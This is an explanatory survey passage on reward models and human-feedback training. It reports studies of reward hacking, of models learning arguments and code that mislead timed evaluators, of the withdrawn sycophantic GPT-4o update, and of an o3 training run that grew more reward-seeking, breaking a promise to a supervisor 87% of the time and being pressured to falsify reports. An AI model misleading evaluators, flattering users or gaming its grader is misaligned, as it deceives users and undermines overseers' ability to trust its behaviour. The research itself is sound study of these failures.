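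They then used PPO to train the same language model against 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Mismatched with the policy | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

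Three of the mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different model built from the same base model as Tulu. The other two were trained only on a dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest test score (72.9) also gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling. But PPO with this reward model raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

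The published scores give a correlation of about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three trained on flipped preferences. A single correlation is therefore not very informative here, because its sign depends on which reward models the researchers included. Among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap on the test made almost no difference to the policy. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the results show how much each reward model could improve the policy, but not how much the policy would deteriorate with longer training.

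RM-Bench reports a smaller comparison of the same kind, using four reward models trained on different preference datasets and the policies trained against them with PPO. Across mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' results was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, but these points are not independent because they come from only four reward models. The paper also used accuracy on hard comparisons for mathematics and safety but on matched styles for code, which may have raised the correlation for RM-Bench.

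Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts what people think of the model trained with it. They used nine popular reward models to score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to every prompt with a lower-scoring one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and a few unaltered ones over six days in September 2024.

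The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked whole language models against each other had almost no correlation with the ratings, and scores on the original RewardBench had a negative one. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

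With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because Frick and colleagues tried many measures and 0.77 was among the highest. The votes record approval, so the result is about human judgement, not task success. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlations for accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, while those for accuracy on questions with checkable answers stayed the same.

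### When a perfect ranking trains slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, gave a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the policy's answers, and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the push on answer y is proportional to

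π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its score and r̄ the policy's average score. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, every push is tiny, even if the scores are in exactly the right order.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time, a poor one half the time and gibberish almost never. Two reward models score each kind of output from 0 to 1.

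| Reward model | Good answer | Poor answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Flawed ranking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The perfect reward model gives the good answer a push of 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. The flawed model ranks gibberish above the poor answer, but it gives the good answer a push of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so training goes 100 times as fast. The perfect model uses almost all of its scale to separate gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help a policy that hardly ever writes gibberish.

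Razin and colleagues measure the separation between scores by their variance across the policy's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. This bound holds for ordinary language models, but their proof that training with an accurate reward model can be far slower than with an inaccurate one assumes the simplest case, in which the policy has a separate parameter for each answer.

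The variance of the rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. A reward model that separates programs that run from programs that crash, but scores all the running ones alike, would suit a policy that often writes broken code. It would give nearly the same score to every program from a policy whose code nearly always runs, and that policy might learn more from a reward model that distinguishes clear code from clumsy code.

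To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with an existing reward model standing in for the true objective. They built five proxies from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, and a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

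After one pass through the training prompts, the squeezed reward model raised the true score much less than more error-prone ones did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the true score more than training on the true score did. With longer training, gains from the proxies levelled off sooner than gains from the true score and could reverse, as expected from overoptimisation.

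The source of the test pairs mattered too. The proxy trained only on the public dataset was 76.2% accurate on that dataset's answers but 58.7% accurate on the policy's. The proxy trained only on the policy's answers was 63.0% accurate on the public dataset's answers and 66.0% accurate on the policy's. The first proxy would have scored higher on a standard benchmark, which uses other models' answers, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were more accurate on other models' answers than on the policy's trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

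Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but in preliminary experiments it didn't change the pattern. Training estimates each update from a sample of answers, and scaling up the scores also scales up the noise in those estimates. High variance alone isn't enough to train a better model either. In another experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate and the true score did not rise to match.

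Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so none of this affects it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted best-of-N results far better than PPO results. Low variance may partly explain why their mismatched reward models did so badly, though the researchers did not test this.

### What a useful test would measure

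The most informative pairs would contain answers that the policy the developer intends to train gives to its training prompts. The developer could measure both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on those answers, and examine the weakest subject separately.

A useful test would also focus on the highest-scoring answers, since selection and training favour those. For one such measure, Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers from the same language model to each question in a set with checkable solutions. They then recorded how often the reward model's highest-scoring answer was correct as the number of answers increased. On a set of programming problems, for many reward models, that answer was correct less often as the number increased. Such a test would clearly show the flaw in the 98% example, because best-of-32 would return a bad answer 28% of the time.

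This measure predicted the arena ratings less well than plain accuracy did. Frick and colleagues think it may be more useful for methods with a greater risk of overoptimisation than DPO, but they left testing this to future experiments. In their DPO training, the reward model scored only answers from the starting policy, so the policy had less chance to find the reward model's weak points.

Pairwise accuracy remains useful because it is easy to measure. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while Frick and colleagues needed nine training runs and thousands of votes to compare nine reward models directly. Sriraman and Block's guarantee on best-of-N also holds when the pairwise error is small and N is well chosen.

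Accuracy can rule out bad reward models, but it doesn't identify the best one. In the PPO experiment, all three reward models that scored 42.0 or less gave worse results than any of the nine matched ones, but above about 50, a higher score brought no further gain. That threshold may not apply to other policies or tasks. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the top-ranked reward model's training recipe in their own training set-up rather than simply download the model.

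## Does training on approval make answers more convincing without making them more correct?

Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, but researchers have not established how often ordinary RLHF does this. The best-known experiment found a large effect on real evaluators, but in its reading task the reward model did not have access to the text needed to check an answer. Other evidence comes from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew and from studies of sycophancy at different stages of training.

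Persuasive errors are harder to catch than most kinds of overoptimisation. If a policy gets a high score by repeating "the", anyone who reads the output will reject it. But when a flawed argument persuades readers as well as the reward model, human approval rises with the score, and a developer who checks the model by asking people will see an improvement.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

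In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness and human approval separately, before and after training, on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's unit tests, about 34 per problem.

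For QuALITY, the researchers trained two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena comparisons. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a third, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. It imitated these people's judgement of code reasonably well, but it wasn't learned, so the programming result isn't direct evidence about learned reward models.

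Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the QuALITY answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

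| Measure, before and after training | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

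Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in evaluators' errors either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. The evidence is weakest for programming, where only ten people took part and the increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

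The evaluators' comments help explain how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, an evaluator spotted a missing condition in the original model's clearly organised program, which passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's program passed 32.6% of them, but it passed all three tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it.

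Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose much less. This suggests that the effect came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in this work's code while trying to build on it, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The QuALITY reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. Their scores could therefore reflect whether an argument sounded right, but not whether the passage supported it.

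The policy also had little information. The code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. Because it could not work out the right answer to most questions, the main way it could still earn more reward was to argue better.

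They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but went back to shortened passages and hid the passage from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the gain. The choice of reward probably mattered too, since Wen and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they rewarded correctness directly.

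This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness unchanged on this task. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They counted reward hacking only when reward rose and accuracy fell, and found none by that definition, even with the shortened passages. But people can be misled without any fall in accuracy if their approval rises for reasons other than correctness. In the corrected version, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training. Nobody has tested whether readers would find those answers more convincing than the wrong ones the model gave before training.

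The task-specific reward model lacked the passage too, and it has also not been tested in a corrected form. The programming task has not been rerun with corrections either, though its faults were milder. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the prompt, and the programs could not exceed 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

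The original authors replied that they had withheld the passage deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long text, and that the human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other information to help them. The original authors also pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts, and they still describe the effect as unintended.

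Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard RLHF, but they withheld the passage from the reward models and gave it to their human evaluators. The reward models therefore had less information than the people they were standing in for. Withholding the passage would make sense in a study of how models behave under a judge who can't check their work. The paper doesn't discuss either restriction. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take this for shorthand.

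The 45 evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the policy was trained, and the re-examination doesn't contradict this. The experiment still shows that a policy trained against a judge that can't check answers against the passage can learn arguments that persuade people who do have the passage, at least when they have only three minutes. It does not show that the same thing happens when the policy and the reward model can both read the passage.

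### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in real products. In those cases, the approval came from users rather than paid annotators. In one such case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

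OpenAI had trained the GPT-4o update with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become supportive but disingenuous.

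Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff spend considerable time talking to each new model, in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

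Karpathy had used the same phrase to criticise reward models, but here expert testers noticed something that aggregate approval missed. They knew OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave, and they could form a view over long conversations. A thumbs-up records only that one user liked one answer. The user trial may well have measured approval accurately. If so, the failure lay in the gap between human judgement and the true objective.

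However, the testers' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so we can't tell from this case how reliable such impressions are. The case is also weak evidence about the effect of user ratings, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no experiment that separated them. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good.

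### When does optimisation increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. Suppose that the starting policy agrees with probability p and corrects the user otherwise. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

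Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers, where r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate training changes little.

Suppose the policy agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, and every correction scores 0. With β = 1, training raises agreement to 54%.

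The direction of the change can depend on how hard a developer trains. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 5. Corrections score higher on average, and with a strong penalty (β = 5) agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With a weaker penalty (β = 1) it rises to 71%, because the few agreeing answers that score 5 become much more likely. A developer who tested only the lightly trained policy would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

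Shapira and colleagues also traced the difference in scores to the people who compare answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive. This average can be negative even if a majority prefers agreement in most pairs. For example, if people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11 and corrections score higher on average.

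They suggest that the bias towards agreement will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this. If they are right, ratings from ChatGPT users should show more of the bias than ratings from Ouyang's labellers, who mostly had not written the prompts they judged.

Shapira and colleagues tested the main prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N produced more sycophancy as N grew, and on the rest it produced less. This result is more convincing because the researchers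 had sorted the prompts using answers from a different language model. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, though this comparison alone can't show that the difference in scores caused the increase.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Training on preferences isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models from pretraining to release, using 13 versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured the probability the models gave each option in multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is B".

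A remark changes a model's answer only if it shifts the probabilities by more than the answer's existing lead. In log-odds, a shift of 2 changes an answer with a lead of 1, while a larger shift of 3 leaves an answer with a lead of 5 unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining makes these leads much larger. Counting changed answers can therefore make a released model look less sycophantic than its pretrained version even when remarks influence it just as much.

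Every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking but widened the differences in three of the five model families.

The pattern was different when the researchers objected to a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the reply instead named a wrong answer, models trained beyond pretraining switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

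The tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tulu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave in most often, and preference training with DPO reduced the rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase this tendency, depending on the rest of the training process, which fits the condition Shapira and colleagues derived.

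Yao and colleagues argue that other studies disagree about where sycophancy begins partly because the studies measured different behaviours. Their own measurements cover only single-letter answers and one round of objection, so they don't show how these models would behave after reasoning at length, or whether people would find the resulting answers convincing.

### Learning what the grader rewards

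A policy can learn habits that its judge rewards without representing the judge at all. It might also learn to work out what the judge rewards and act accordingly, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this at four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

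A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically when the same answer satisfies both users and grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore made the two preferences conflict. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the model serves the grader, the first copy should use single quotation marks more often than the second.

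They repeated this for three features of coding style and for conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

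Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to complete its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

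In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it learned from any documents, so the main change came from the belief that the grader valued honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it struggled with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader's preference on three of four tests. They also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. For one coding feature, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

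These results raise the possibility, left open by the studies of persuasion and sycophancy, that a reward-seeking model could change its behaviour as soon as it formed a new belief about its judge, without further training. Its good behaviour in a test might also depend on believing that someone is grading it, which would make approval a worse guide to how it behaves when nobody is checking.

These results are not direct evidence about human raters. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, and the o3 run rewarded task performance rather than human approval. No person judged the outputs, so the study doesn't show whether the later versions were more convincing. Siding with the grader even meant going against what users wanted. A model trained on people's ratings might learn to track its raters in the same way, and the method could test this by giving two copies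 of such a model opposite beliefs about what those raters like.

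## How can a summary be judged?

People who rely on a summary usually can't tell what it got wrong or left out, because they haven't read the original. Researchers therefore show both texts to other people and ask them for an overall verdict or for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy. People giving an overall verdict put too little weight on factual errors. Separate ratings are more informative, but people still miss many errors even when asked only about accuracy.

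### Qualities that conflict

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and it has good coverage if it includes the important points. It should also be short and coherent, meaning easy to follow on its own. Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. Adding an important point improves coverage, for example, but makes the summary longer and creates another chance for a mistake.

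Stiennon and colleagues faced this problem when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, an employee had forgotten to give their boss the schedule from a second job. Rated as a summary, the post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", scored 7 out of 7 for both accuracy and coherence, but only 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

In another post, the writer was anxious about shopping for wedding dresses without a mother, who had left when the writer was 14. One summary mentioned doubts about trying on dresses, which the writer had never expressed, and doubts about the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. If labellers in general split this way on the pair, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score the inaccurate summary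 higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

Stiennon and colleagues told labellers to give most weight to the essence of the post, then clarity, then accuracy, but set no fixed rule for trading one against another. The right balance depends on the reader. Someone deciding which Reddit posts to open can tolerate a slight distortion, but a doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes can't.

### What the Reddit experiment found

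Labellers preferred summaries from the models trained on comparisons to the human-written ones, and these models also did well on separate seven-point ratings. They scored higher than models trained only to imitate human summaries on every quality, with the largest gap on coverage. The largest model trained on comparisons received an overall score of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written ones. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

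The researchers then trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the most heavily trained policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It continued with a string of question marks, some swearing and a plea for help. The policy's other summaries used many of the same phrases but still gave the rough gist of each post.

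The pleas may have come from the training data, since about two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and people often write such posts to ask for advice. In a later test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for anything. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

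The reward models were still better than the standard automatic measure, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating models, but on about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score instead, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

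### Do people still write better summaries?

By 2023, some researchers thought that language models had largely solved summarisation. Pu, Gao and Wan found that people preferred models' summaries to human ones, and titled their paper *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. Another group found that models' news summaries were about as good as ones newly written by professional freelancers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and reports conflicting results.

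They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5, in the versions available between March and May 2026. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, sets of news articles on one event, recorded research talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 samples, three annotators saw one human summary and five model summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (roughly, coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

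Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. In the overall rankings, the human summary beat each model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI tools. The table shows the human summaries' lead over the average of the five models, first for the published summaries and then for the new ones. Each row covers 24 samples.

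| Source | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.40, then 0.45 | 0.34, then 0.38 | −0.10, then −0.08 |
| Science for the public | 0.34, then 0.43 | 0.37, then 0.45 | −0.11, then −0.08 |
| News from several sources | 0.38, then 0.44 | 0.32, then 0.38 | −0.06, then −0.08 |
| Research talks | 0.35, then 0.39 | 0.29, then 0.32 | −0.12, then −0.09 |
| European Union law | 0.45, then 0.51 | 0.38, then 0.44 | −0.05, then −0.05 |

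LLM judges, like the annotators, rated human summaries as more informative and more faithful. On the scientific papers, the gap in the judges' informativeness scores grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. When they included them, GPT-5.4's summaries went from slightly below the human summaries on coherence to above them.

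These results apply to particular models that wrote each summary in one pass, and stronger models have appeared since. When Liu and colleagues had the models check and revise their drafts, the human win rate on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64% on a smaller sample. Some of the novels may run to more than 100,000 characters. Checking every claim against a source that long takes hours, so the faithfulness ratings for those novels probably rest partly on impressions.

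### Why earlier studies disagreed

The models in the earlier studies were older and weaker, so the change in results must come from the texts, the human summaries or the way people judged them. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the change to asking for one overall verdict, because judges can overlook missing content when a summary reads smoothly. But their own annotators also ranked the summaries overall, and they preferred the human ones.

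One possible reason is that these annotators had also rated informativeness and faithfulness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared two groups who scored the same answers for overall quality. One group first checked each answer for specific errors, and its overall scores correlated more strongly with those errors. Someone who has just rated a summary's faithfulness may therefore judge its overall quality differently from someone who has only read it.

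The choice of human summary matters as well, because a model can beat poor ones without writing very good summaries itself. A popular dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles uses the sites' bullet-point highlights as its reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers rated an article's first three sentences higher than these highlights, at 6.23 against 5.54 out of seven. Most of that lead came from length, but a small advantage remained after they adjusted for it. They also examined 20 sets of highlights that had lost badly. Thirteen left out a key point, often because they were written as if the reader had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

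The result of a fact check also depends on what evidence it allows. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split a summary into separate claims and look for evidence for each. With the source as the only evidence, human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average on four of the datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. On science for the public, human summaries scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. People who explain research to a general audience often add background that is true but isn't in the paper, and a source-only check counts it as unsupported. When the methods could also search the web, human summaries scored higher on science for the public too.

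The right kind of check depends on who the summary is for. A reader who wants to know what a paper claims can be misled by even a true addition, because they may take it for one of the paper's claims. But a reader new to the subject may need the addition to understand the rest.

### Measuring faithfulness automatically

Checking claims by hand is too slow for training, so researchers have built many automatic measures. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) sorts them into three families. Similarity measures compare the wording or meaning of the summary with that of a human summary or the source. Question-answering measures generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match. Entailment measures use a model trained to decide whether one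 text follows from another.

Automatic measures of factuality all make mistakes, and even the best can miss subtle errors or give accurate summaries low scores. Ye and colleagues therefore scored pairs of similarly worded summaries with one similarity measure and one entailment measure, and trained only on the pairs where both measures scored the same summary higher. This improved automatic factuality scores for models of several kinds and sizes. But both measures can make the same mistake, and discarding disagreements doesn't remove the pairs where that happens.

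Researchers usually choose the measure of summary quality that agrees best with human labels, so errors in the labels can lead them to choose the wrong one.

### One false sentence in three

Suppose a town library is about to close for repairs, and a news summary reads: "The library will close in May. The repairs will cost £2 million. It will reopen as a museum." The first two sentences are true and score 1 each, while the third is false and scores 0. Most researchers assume a strict rule that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is, so the summary gets the lowest sentence score, 0. The average is 0.67. People often label a summary like this faithful, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that human labels are closer to the average than to the strict rule.

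One study used four benchmarks that label each summary as either faithful or not. Five open language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored each sentence of a summary separately. The study then tested whether the human labels correlated better with the lowest sentence score or with the average. On HaluEval, for example, the labels' correlation with the largest model's scores was 0.39 for the lowest score and 0.47 for the average.

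They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged an error. For each benchmark, an annotator checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the average fitted better | Faithful-labelled summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
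| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The result is clear on two benchmarks and mixed on the other two, but a small difference between the correlations doesn't rule out the bias. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the correlation for the average was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

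The correlations depend on LLM judges, whose mistakes affect the strict rule more than the average score. A judge that wrongly flags one true sentence in ten would reject 27% of faithful three-sentence summaries under the strict rule, but would lower their average score only to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before this undermined their test, and compared the judges with hand labels for 492 sentences. All five stayed within the limits, although one came close on AggreFact-Other, with an error rate of 28.6% against a limit of 32.2%. The audit is more direct evidence of errors in the labels, but it is small. Many of the errors it confirmed were stray website text, especially in HaluEval, so some may reflect how the dataset was built.

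People in the study may have noticed false sentences and forgiven them, or they may have overlooked them. The study doesn't establish which, because both would produce much the same pattern. If a reader catches each false sentence half the time, a summary with one will pass half the time and a summary with two will pass a quarter of the time, so the labels will track the share of true sentences. Stricter instructions might stop people forgiving errors, but people who overlook errors need more time, or a task that has them check the summary one sentence at a time.

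In either case, a reward model that learned these labels perfectly would score mostly accurate summaries highly, and a faithfulness measure that takes an average would appear to outperform one that applies the strict rule.

### Confident wording hides errors

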